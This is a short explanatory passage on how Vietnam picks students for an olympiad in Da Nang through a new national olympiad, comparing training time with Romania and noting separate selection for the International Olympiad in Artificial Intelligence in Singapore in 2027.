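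Vietnam is choosing its team for Da Nang through a new national olympiad, open to lower and upper secondary students. The preliminary round was set for 18 October 2026 and the final for 10 January 2027 in Hanoi. VNA's *In the News* gives the same dates. The winners will have less than seven weeks to train together. Romania planned to choose its team after a training camp in the 2026 season, which could give its students more than half a year.

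As in Great Britain, students qualify for IOAI separately. Vietnam's education ministry selects the IOAI team, and FPT (2026), the technology company that supplies the exam platform, reported 1,188 entrants for eight places. A student could try for both olympiads. IOAI meets in Singapore from 4 July 2027, four months after the winter olympiad closes in Da Nang, so the two will be held in the same region in the same year for the first time.
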